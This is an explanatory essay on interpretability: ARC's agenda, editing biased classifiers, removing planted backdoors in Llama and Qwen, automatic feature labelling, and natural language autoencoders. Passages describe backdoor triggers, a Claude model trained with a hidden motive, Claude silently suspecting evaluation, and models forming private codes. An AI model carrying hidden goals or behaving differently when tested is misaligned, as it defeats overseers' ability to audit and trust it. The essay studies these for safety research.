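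Christiano responded in 2026 that ARC's plan had changed. The group had once been prepared to accept some results of computation as brute facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. Christiano came to see this as dangerous, since one might then also accept "the model tells the truth" as a brute fact. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation, and to accept only facts about data from the outside world, preferring the simplest ones. An example of a simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves well when asked is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts shouldn't select it.

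The new plan also doesn't require choosing which behaviours to explain. A network with a trillion parameters would get one explanation, about as large as the network, covering all the structure it had learned, and the estimator would spend more computing time to handle finer details. The plan therefore answers the objection by making the task larger. Christiano acknowledged that separating facts about the data from facts about the computation still needs real work, and thought ARC could test its ideas once it could explain networks in purely computational settings, such as board games. The AlgZoo networks already provide such a setting, and ARC can't yet explain most of them.

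Christiano divides ARC's plan into two bets in *Returning to ARC*, which announced his return as executive director. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that if gradient descent can produce a network, it can also produce the explanation. He gives the second bet less than a 50% chance.

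He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the group's work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real-world data, and to use them to answer questions that sampling can't. Including smaller benefits, he expects ARC's work to lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20 to 19.6 percent. He thinks this justifies the effort because few other projects would still help if current alignment methods stopped working. He sees a significant chance that, if the plan is going to fail, ARC will find out within six to twelve months. He is prepared to abandon any method whose computing requirements grow faster than those of training the network itself.

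## Editing a model with and without labels

Developers who learn that a model contains a harmful mechanism will want to estimate how often it will act and to remove it. A circuit gives them a list of parts they could change. Without labels, the list doesn't show which parts to change and which to keep, so developers need another way to decide.

### A classifier that learned gender instead of profession

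In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used labels to repair a biased classifier. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, to tell professors from nurses in short professional biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender. They then tested the classifiers on a balanced set, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The Pythia classifier named the right profession 61.9 percent of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time.

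Their method, SHIFT, starts with an automated circuit search. The nodes are sparse-autoencoder features and error nodes, and for each one the program estimates

effect = loss with the node set to zero − normal loss,

where the loss is −ln(probability of the right profession). Suppose, with invented numbers, that zeroing one feature lowers the probability of "nurse" from 0.9 to 0.6 on a nurse's biography. The loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so the effect is 0.40. The program averages the effects over the training biographies and keeps the nodes whose average is large enough. It found 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

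A person then read the passages on which each feature was most active and the words it made more likely, and decided whether the feature was relevant to someone's profession. One irrelevant feature promoted language associated with women. The person marked 55 of the 67 Pythia features and 43 of the 46 Gemma features as irrelevant, and the researchers set those features to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies, using the edited activations.

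The table gives the percentage of professions predicted correctly on the balanced set. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

| Classifier | Pythia, all | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, all | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
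| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Features chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 5.6 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

Removing random features had no effect, so the improvement came from which features were removed. After retraining, the edited classifiers did about as well as classifiers trained on balanced data, although SHIFT never used that data to make its edits.

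The researchers also tried SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They then let a program choose the neurons using the balanced data, which SHIFT's human judge didn't have. The result was still much worse, because the neurons that carried information about gender also carried information about profession. Shi and colleagues note that this comparison changes two things at once, since the researchers set features to zero but neurons to their average values.

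The concept bottleneck is a separate classifier that only receives measures of how closely a biography matches a list of hand-picked keywords. On Gemma, it beat the version of SHIFT that skips retraining, but on Pythia it did worse than that version. Shi and colleagues add that the Gemma classifier used the layer that generalised worst, which left the most room for improvement. They also say that nobody compared SHIFT with a simple direction trained to detect gender.

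### What the human judgement supplied

The circuit contained the features that affected the classifier's answers, but a large effect was not evidence that a feature was illegitimate. "Nurses are women" and "nurses do nursing" fit every training biography equally well, so no calculation from the biographies and their profession labels could identify the rule the developers wanted. The person knew that men can be nurses, but had to recognise which features were about gender to apply that knowledge.

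Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) later turned SHIFT into an automatic test of how well autoencoders separate concepts, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. The Gemma classifier they trained on the biased biographies relied mainly on profession, so they ran the procedure in reverse, removing profession features to make the classifier better at detecting gender. Its accuracy on gender rose from 64 to 83 percent, and its accuracy on profession fell from 86 to 65 percent. Whether this kind of edit repairs or damages a classifier depends on which signal someone has called unwanted.

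Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human judge in two ways. In the first, a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read examples for each feature and scored how closely it was related to each concept. This keeps the labels and has a machine write them, with moderate agreement between machine and human ratings. The second is a rule that needs no descriptions. The researchers train a probe to detect gender and give each feature the score

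(feature direction · probe weights) × (average activation on one gender − average activation on the other).

One editing rule is to remove the features with the largest scores, whether positive or negative. Across many autoencoders, test results with and without a language model's filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the version without the filter was a reasonable substitute for comparing autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for autoencoders, dropped the language model and kept the rule, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still uses the rule.

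The rule uses gender labels on the biographies. SHIFT was meant for cases where nobody has such labels or has yet noticed that gender is the problem. This matters little for measuring autoencoders, because the experimenters created the bias and know what it is. But a developer whose model has an unexplained fault can't train a probe for the cause without first guessing it.

### Was the test too easy?

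The biography task may not have needed a circuit. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a critique of the experiment, reports 85.6 percent accuracy after removing only the 10 marked features immediately after Pythia's embedding layer, where the model has done little more than look up each word. Removing all 55 features gave 88.5 percent. In the same paper, an ordinary classifier trained on an early layer, with pronouns and gendered titles deleted from the biographies, scored 93.7 percent overall and 89.2 percent on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining.

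Someone has to know about the bias before they can delete the words, but a person reading the features might discover it. Still, if SHIFT worked here mostly because it in effect deleted words, it might fail wherever deleting words would. Removing only the 45 features from later in the model gave 84 percent accuracy overall but 58.5 percent on the worst group, which is weak evidence that SHIFT can do more than delete words.

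Marks and colleagues had a harder problem in mind. A model trained on people's ratings may learn to seek approval instead of behaving well, which is similar to the human simulator problem. Deleting a list of words would not solve this. The critic knew of no study that had tried to separate concepts such as flattery and correctness in a model that scores answers, and suggested testing SHIFT on that kind of case. A person would have to recognise a feature for "this will please the reader", which is likely to be harder than recognising one for "she".

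### Removing a backdoor with a learned mask

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) edited models without labelling any of their parts. They planted backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B by fine-tuning each model on 1,000 examples, a tenth of which contained a trigger. One backdoor made the model refuse ordinary requests, another made it produce harmful text, and a third made it misclassify news articles.

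To remove a backdoor, the method learns a mask, as some circuit searches do, but over neurons instead of edges. The researchers extend the term "neuron" to units in the attention blocks. In simplified form, the mask for the cleaned model minimises

error on ordinary inputs + error on triggered inputs + penalty for units switched off.

Both error terms use the model's answer without the trigger as the target. A second mask is trained at the same time to isolate a small circuit that produces the backdoor behaviour by itself, and a further penalty applies when both masks keep the same units. The program rounds the masks to 0 or 1 throughout training, not only at the end, but ignores the rounding when it calculates gradients. Training the masks took only 100 examples per backdoor.

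The table shows attack success (the percentage of triggered inputs on which the backdoor worked) before and after removal. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model and backdoor | Units removed | Attack success, same dataset | Attack success, new dataset | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0.4 | 68.8 → 67.2 |
| Llama, harmful text | 0.13% | 90.6 → 5.5 | 96.1 → 5.5 | 69.4 → 67.9 |
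| Llama, wrong category | 0.14% | 100 → 15.2 | 100 → 30.1 | 69.7 → 66.4 |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8 → 1.2 | 99.6 → 5.5 | 75.5 → 75.7 |
| Qwen, harmful text | 0.13% | 85.6 → 6.3 | 89.5 → 6.3 | 76.1 → 74.6 |
| Qwen, wrong category | 0.08% | 100 → 10.9 | 100 → 6.6 | 77.2 → 76.3 |

Removing well under one percent of the units mostly disabled each backdoor and slightly reduced general ability. Removal worked least well on the backdoor that made Llama put articles in the wrong categories. Its trigger was a poetic style instead of a fixed string of characters, and it still worked on 30.1 percent of articles from a new source.

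Attack success can be misleading by itself. When Yu and colleagues trained the masks without the rounding technique, attack success for Llama's refusal backdoor also fell to zero, but the edit broke the model. Its score on school mathematics fell to zero, and its MMLU score fell to 25.9 percent, about what guessing would give.

The researchers conclude that the backdoor is separate from the model's ordinary abilities. Their figures support this for the few units that had to be removed, but not for the whole mechanism. The circuit that could run the refusal backdoor by itself contained about 1.7 percent of Llama's units, and nearly all of those were also in the cleaned model. A person reading that circuit would probably have found many parts with legitimate uses. Choosing which units to remove didn't require knowing what they meant, because the error on ordinary inputs penalised removing units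 needed for those inputs.

### What an unlabelled edit has to be given

The term for triggered inputs directs the mask at the backdoor. To calculate it, the developers need inputs containing the trigger and an acceptable answer to each. The calculation would not favour removing a second backdoor that nobody knew about. The unlabelled detectors tested on backdoors could help, since the inputs they flag might supply the missing examples. People would still have to confirm that the model's outputs on those inputs were bad.

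This approach would not switch off gender in the biased classifier if the mask were trained only on the biased biographies, because gender helps to predict the profession in every one of them. If the data also included a few dozen biographies of male nurses and female professors, switching off gender would reduce the error. Unlabelled editing therefore needs data in which the bad cause and the good one lead to different predictions. Labelled editing does not need such data, provided that the bad cause has its own feature and a person recognises it.

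However, developers who have the examples can also use them for ordinary training. The classifier trained on balanced biographies, which used no circuit, did better than SHIFT before retraining. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the units in a backdoor's circuit removed the backdoor about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. This changed around one percent of the parameters, which saves computation but doesn't let developers do anything new. To offer more than that saving, an unlabelled circuit would have to improve the edit itself, for instance by making it more precise or harder to undo.

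### Does knowing the location help?

For several years the evidence suggested that it might not. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied edits that replace one fact in a language model with another. Researchers had been choosing which layer to edit by *causal tracing*. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model they studied, GPT-J, gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns:

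tracing effect = (restored − noisy) ÷ (original − noisy).

If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5, and researchers would take this as a sign that those layers held much of the information.

Hase and colleagues compared the tracing effect with the success of edits at different layers, for 652 facts. At the layer that people usually edited, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 percent. The edits worked well, often in layers where tracing showed little sign of the fact. Even for a version of the task designed to resemble tracing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

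This result is about overwriting an answer, which is easier than erasing the knowledge behind it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether edits survived a change in the form of the question or retraining on the old facts. In one task, they changed which sport the model associated with certain athletes. Editing only the components chosen for their effect on the output often worked no better than training the whole model. They suspected that this method favours the components that turn stored knowledge into an answer, so the knowledge itself remains and the model can still use it in other ways.

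The researchers therefore looked for the MLP layers that first retrieve an athlete's sport, and trained only those. The edits were more robust, so knowing what a component did was more useful than knowing only that it mattered. But a program could apply much of this knowledge without any words. For a second set of facts, the researchers first found the components that acted directly on the output, and then the MLP layers that acted most strongly through those components. Both steps use only the graph's connections, although people drew on their understanding of how models recall facts to choose the rule.

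In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models to memorise the personal details of invented people. They allowed each group of profiles to change only a preselected five percent of the eligible weights, so the true location of the information was known. They then used existing methods to erase some of the profiles, and measured how well the size and direction of the weight changes identified that location. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best method had an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance, even though the model had largely stopped giving the addresses.

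The researchers compared this with a simple method given a list of the weights to change. It scored 0.915 and erased the addresses slightly better. They then fine-tuned the edited models on other people's details and asked for each erased address up to 200 times. The model edited using the true location leaked the fewest addresses, though the best ordinary method was equally resistant for phone and licence numbers. The list didn't describe what any weight did, so a correct location can improve an edit without labels. The method still needed examples of what to forget, and the researchers had arranged for the information to be in one place. They caution that a memory may be spread more widely in ordinary models.

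A correct location can also go out of date when developers train the model further. According to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), circuits made mainly of MLP blocks, which tend to hold factual knowledge, mostly stay where they are during training, while skills that depend on attention are more likely to move to other components. The paper gives this as the reason that targeting a located circuit clearly beats targeting random components in only some studies. An automated search can find an unlabelled circuit again after each round of training, but someone who had labelled the old circuit by hand would have to check whether the labels still applied.

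## How hard readable labels are to get

Jenner's fourth premise was that labels are much harder to get than the subgraph. This described the field well when Jenner wrote in 2024. Arora, Wu and colleagues noted in *ADAG* (2026) that all earlier work on tracing circuits had relied on people to decide what each feature did. *ADAG* is one of several papers that use language models to do this instead.

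### Reading a graph by hand

The attribution graph for a short factual prompt in the small model Gemma-2-2B routinely contains 600 to 5,000 features. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites a report that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read the graph for one prompt. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would take a year of full-time work.

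Some features take much longer to label than others. Ameisen and colleagues found it easiest to label features that respond to particular words and features that make particular words more likely. The first kind is common in early layers and the second in late ones. Features in the middle layers were more abstract. To label one of these, the researchers might look at the passages in which it was active, the words it promoted or suppressed, and the features it was connected to.

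The labels did not always fit every feature well. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the researchers associated one group of features with Jordan, but a feature in that group responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They sometimes started from labels written by software, but generally found human labels more reliable. Even imperfect labels helped them find a lot of structure in the graphs.

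By comparison, attribution patching can score every edge of a model in three passes. Premise 4 was clearly true when people wrote the labels.

### Does an explanation have to be short?

In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano argues that finding an explanation people can understand is probably much harder than finding any explanation at all. If so, requiring readability adds a lot of difficulty by itself, apart from how slowly people work or whether large networks have any explanation that a person could follow. The explanations ARC is looking for don't have to meet this requirement.

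The same essay also gives a reason to think the extra difficulty is sometimes small. Christiano imagines a neuron that represents whether a person is in front of a camera. Researchers could confirm its role by checking that it leads the model to predict a face and that it is usually active when a person is there. Christiano thinks finding the neuron would be the hard part. Real networks are unlikely to be so simple, but the example suggests that labeling a node takes little extra work when the node matches a concept people already have.

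Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that short explanations of large models exist. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If such compression were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be much simpler. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago. They also warn that compression loses unusual cases, where the risks often are.

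This is a good argument against replacing a model with a paragraph, but a label only has to show a person what one part of the weights is for, and the weights are still there. The warning about unusual cases does apply to anyone who relies on the label alone. A program that runs the circuit still uses the weights, so it keeps at least some of the detail that the label leaves out, which is a reason to keep the circuit even after somebody has labelled it.

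Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more hopeful. They point out that a network can deal with new inputs only by learning regularities, and that regularities allow shorter descriptions. A list of a pendulum's positions over time can be very long, but an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce it. Their *principle of explanatory optimism* is the stronger claim that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They present it as a conjecture, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true.

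A short description can still be hard to understand, as a zip file is. The quality of an explanation also depends on the reader's concepts and purposes. Someone who wants to roughly steer a model needs less precision than someone who wants a guarantee.

A network might therefore use a compact algorithm built from concepts that nobody has yet. In a later paper in the same series, Ayonrinde proposes teaching people such concepts. For example, if a chess program judges positions by an idea that no player has named, players might learn the idea by studying well-chosen positions, and researchers could then use it in a label. This would let people label more nodes, but anyone reading those labels would first have to learn the concepts.

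### Letting language models write the labels

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual method of automatic labelling in 2023. A program collects the passages on which a neuron or feature is most active. A language model, the *explainer*, reads them and describes what they have in common. A second model, the *simulator*, receives only the description and some text, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each word. The score of the label is

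score = correlation between the real activations and the predicted ones.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activity, and 0 means they are unrelated to it.

Arora and colleagues extended this method from single neurons to whole circuits. Their program first finds the MLP neurons that most affect the model's likeliest next tokens. For each neuron *m*, it makes one list of how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activity, and another of how much the neuron contributed to the score of each possible next token:

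contribution of input token *i* = x_i × ∂m/∂x_i

contribution to next token *j* = m × ∂logit_j/∂m.

The program then groups neurons whose lists are similar. Two neurons' overall similarity on a prompt is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the similarity of their input lists and *b* is the similarity of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. The result is zero whenever *a* or *b* is zero, so two neurons that respond to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions tend to end up in different groups, whereas a simple average could put them together. The researchers choose the number of groups. Language models then write several descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs, and the program keeps the ones with the best scores.

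The researchers compared these descriptions with an expert's on a circuit that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct uses to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. People had already sorted the circuit's neurons into eight groups. The expert's descriptions of inputs scored 0.779 on average and the language model's scored 0.774. For outputs, the expert's averaged 0.648 and the language model's 0.812. The language model had an advantage because the program kept the best of its 20 attempts for each group. The scorer was also a language model, and it may be better at using another language model's descriptions than a person's.

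Birardi and Paulo use fixed rules to write the labels. A language model writes four or five variations on the original prompt, and a program records which word each feature is most active on in each variation. In the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature was most active on "is". In the variations, it was most active on the word just before "capital", which was "is", "the" or "as", so the program labelled it "Say (capital)" rather than as a detector of "is".

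For this prompt, the rules sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups, while a person had sorted 21 features into five groups. To compare the two groupings, the researchers gave Gemma-2-2B the same kind of question about a city in each of the other 49 states. They suppressed the features for that city, state or capital, amplified the corresponding features for Dallas, Texas or Austin, and counted how often the answer changed to "Austin".

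| How the amplified features were chosen | Answers changed to "Austin", out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Groups made by the rules | 40 |
| Groups made by a person | 38 |
| About 100 of the most influential features, ignoring the groups | 6 |
| Random features | 0 |

The comparison covers only the Texas side, because nobody had labelled the other 49 graphs by hand and the rules supplied those groups in both cases. Even so, the automatic groups were about as useful as the human ones. The third row shows that the program needed information about which features represented the same thing, as well as which features mattered most. It could have stored the groups as numbers instead of names.

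The rules worked less well on some other subjects. They changed the answer as intended for 78 percent of pairs of fictional characters, where the question was who wrote the book, but for only 42 percent of product pairs and 19 percent of painting pairs. Random features never did better than 8 percent.

Some labels don't need a language model to write them. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) calculate from the weights which tokens should activate a feature most, then run the model to confirm that they do. For features that respond to particular words in any context, these labels were at least as good as those from existing methods. But many features depend on context, and the researchers still use a language model to label those. They warn that this uses one black box to explain another, and that a model writing labels could mislead people.

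### A high score and a true label

Suppose a neuron is active on French text and hardly ever on English. An explainer labels it "French", and a simulator given that label predicts the neuron's activity almost perfectly on a mixture of the two languages. But the neuron might respond to accented letters, in which case the label would fail on Portuguese and on French typed without accents. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that Bills and colleagues warned that their scoring can't distinguish what a neuron does from something that merely correlates with it.

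Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which the sentences that most activated a certain neuron shared an obvious pattern. When the researchers switched to another dataset, the neuron responded most to sentences of a different kind.

Automatic labels can also score well on networks that have learned nothing. Birardi and Paulo cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that these labels could score about as well on features from randomly initialised transformers as on features from trained ones. The labels may still be accurate, since a feature in a random network might respond to one word more than to others, and a label could correctly name that word. But a good score doesn't show that the label describes something the network learned or uses.

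Arora and colleagues tested the labelled groups of neurons on a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous medical advice, such as taking five forgotten pills at once. They switched off or doubled each group's activity, generated 50 replies for each setting, and had a language model judge which were harmful. With no intervention, 28 percent of replies were harmful.

| Label of the group | Harmful replies with the group off | Harmful replies with the group doubled |
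|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first label is a good guide because switching off a group that redirects the model towards safety should make harmful advice more common, as it did. The last two labels are misleading on their most natural reading. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful replies, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. Arora and colleagues concluded that the "urgent medication reminders" group was probably involved in following instructions generally.

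A developer who relied only on the labels would probably have kept "medication safety deflection" and switched off "unsafe pill advice framing", and both choices would have been wrong here. The labels summarise which words activate each group and which next tokens it favours, and neither has to match the group's effect on a whole reply. The experiment gave the right answer without the labels, but it needed a judge to decide which replies were harmful.

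### Turning an activation into English

Anthropic has developed a way to get a description without finding a circuit or naming its parts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe the whole residual stream at one layer and one token position. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model that researchers want to study. The *verbalizer* takes an activation *h* and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* takes only this text and tries to produce the original activation. If its attempt is ĥ and the average activation is h̄, then

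score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

Training has two stages. Claude Opus 4.5 first writes summaries of many texts, phrased as guesses about what a language model would be attending to at the end of each text. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, the verbalizer gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the verbalizer's latest descriptions. The final scores for three Claude models were between 0.6 and 0.8.

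The reconstruction score doesn't reward readable English. In early experiments without the first stage, some verbalizers began to write garbled text even as their scores improved. The starting summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's initial style keep the descriptions readable.

The descriptions have already helped researchers diagnose a problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model repeatedly represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote anything in Russian. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

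Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that developers had trained to have a hidden motive. An AI auditor had to find the single cause of dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time when it could use the descriptions, and less than 3 percent of the time when it had only other tools.

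The method replaces human work with a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model, the second stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every position in a 1,000-token conversation would take half a million tokens. People would need another program to search or summarise the descriptions, even though each is in plain English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

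These descriptions may indicate what an activation contains, but not which parts of the network put that content there or use it next, so they don't label a circuit. The verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words. For instance, a model with a backdoor might be unable to describe the trigger even if other methods can detect it.

### Checking the English claim by claim

Descriptions from these autoencoders often contain false statements about the text the model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of these errors stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. The false statements were usually related to the text's subject. For example, on a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention. Statements about general themes were right more often than specific details,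 and a statement was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for their themes and confirm important findings by other means.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited an autoencoder that researchers had released for Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from them, replaced each one with a false alternative, and calculated

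dependence on the claim = score with the original claim − score with the false one.

The score fell noticeably for only about 2 percent of the claims. The other 98 percent may still be true, since a claim can be true without affecting the reconstruction. The test also misses some claims that matter. A similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. But the score held up under paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that it depends on the general subject and very little on the details.

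*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the verbalizer's description of an activation against a rival description by checking which one the reconstructor turned into an activation closer to the real one. When the rival described a different conversation, the original description came closer in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the same description with one claim falsified, the original came closer in 60.2 percent of 35 comparisons. With so few comparisons, that result is not clearly better than chance.

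This judge had the real activation for comparison, which a human reader would not have. But Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's description as the true one. Those descriptions contain errors, so some of the comparisons may have been between two partly false accounts.

A false phrase can also be useful to the reconstructor if the two models have developed a private code. Dingeto found such codes in all five ordinary training runs on small artificial tasks, and a reconstructor trained separately could make little use of them. Larger systems show less sign of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly. Rewording also had little effect in Denamganaï's test.

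All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Safety depends more on claims about what the model believes or intends. When Anthropic tested whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, it found signs in 16 percent of cases that Claude suspected it was being tested, although Claude never wrote this in its reply. The figure was 26 percent on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1 percent in ordinary conversations with users.

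The researchers checked this measure by making test prompts more realistic and by pushing the model's activations towards or away from awareness of being tested. The measure generally changed in the direction they expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but argue that it might represent artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark instead of a belief about being tested. As with the French neuron, it is unclear which label is right, but here no passage of text could settle the question.

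Dingeto proposes changing the model so that people can check some of the verbalizer's claims. During training, small additional predictors push the model to keep chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. In a test on Pythia-160M, a small language model, a new probe distinguished the verbalizer's true statements about those facts from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for an ordinary version of the model. Developers have to choose the facts in advance, so this method can't verify a label for something they didn't think of.

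### Cheap labels and their errors

Automation has made labels much easier to write but has done much less to make them easier to check. A program can now produce a circuit and describe its parts in one run, so Premise 4 still holds for labels that people can rely on but no longer for untested ones. An unlabelled circuit needs testing too, but a program can do much of that by comparing the circuit's output with the model's. To test a label, somebody first has to work out what it predicts and which other explanations would predict the same thing.

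Describing an activation takes more computation than running an unlabelled detector, so it makes sense to describe only the inputs that the detector flags. Generating hundreds of tokens per activation is practical for a few suspicious cases, and people have time to check those descriptions by experiment.

Whether a wrong label is worse than none depends on what people do before they act on it. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 201 plans, one of which involved tampering. Suppose that labels correctly identify a plan as harmless or as tampering 95 percent of the time. An operator who trusts them can dismiss about 190 of the 200 harmless plans and has only about 11 plans left to investigate, but there is a 5 percent chance of dismissing the tampering as well. That could be worthwhile if the operator could not have investigated all 201. But the calculation assumes that the labels are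 as accurate for tampering as for harmless plans. Tampering is rare and unfamiliar, so the labels may well be less accurate for it, and the operator would have few examples to check this.

If people treat a label as a guess, a wrong label usually only wastes their time. The descriptions of the Russian replies contained invented details but still led the researchers to the faulty training data, which they could then examine directly. With an unlabelled graph, they would have had much less idea of where to look.

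A wrong label is more dangerous when people rely on it instead of investigating. The editing method SHIFT depends on a person's judgement of each feature, so wrong labels would lead that person to remove the wrong features. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has heard that these autoencoders reveal a model's true thoughts might treat the absence of suspicious descriptions as evidence that the model is safe, even though the verbalizer's descriptions might have omitted the problem.

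## What is lost when people cannot read the explanation

Wrong labels can mislead people, but having no labels also has drawbacks. Some philosophers would deny that an unlabelled circuit is an explanation, because nobody understands anything better by looking at it. Others hold that an explanation can exist without anyone understanding it.

### Does an explanation have to be understood?

Craver (2014) defends the second view in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*. Craver notes that people use "explain" in several ways. A teacher explains to a class why nerve cells fire, a mathematical model explains it, and the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane explains it. Craver treats the last sense as basic. The ions would make the cell fire even if nobody knew about them, and the lecture and the model explain the firing only if they correctly represent what is responsible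 for it. Craver quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who wrote in 1989 that explanations "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them".

Craver's classroom example distinguishes whether an explanation is true from whether people understand it. A teacher might convince the students that black holes inside the cell cause it to fire. A wrong label is like this lecture, which the students understand and can repeat in the exam even though it is false. A faithful circuit without labels is like an accurate lecture that leaves everyone confused.

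Wilkenfeld's *Functional explaining* defends the opposing view that explanations just are the things that bring about understanding in the right circumstances. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) emphasise that understanding always requires someone who understands. Potochnik's *Scientific Explanation* agrees with Craver that an explanation must represent what is responsible for an event, but argues that it must also be able to create human understanding, and that its audience helps determine which facts explain the event.

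Potochnik's example is vampire bats, which share blood with bats that found no food that night. A biologist who studies natural selection wants to know how bats benefit from sharing, perhaps by receiving blood from others later. A biologist who studies inheritance wants to know whether young bats learn the habit or inherit it genetically. Neither answer would satisfy the other biologist. Potochnik thinks combining them would make a worse explanation for both, because it would wrongly suggest that the benefits of sharing depend on how the habit passes from parent to young. The philosopher David Lewis, by contrast, regarded the whole truth about an event's causes as *the* explanation, from which people select parts to tell each other. A complete record of a network's computation would come close to Lewis's ideal, but on Potochnik's view it would be a poor explanation for almost anyone.

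Interpretability researchers draw on both traditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the field looks for real causes, but the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. They also define *explanatory faithfulness*, which measures how closely the activations an explanation gives for each layer match the model's. This is stricter than requiring the same output, but an unlabelled circuit could meet it, because the definition doesn't require that people can understand the explanation.

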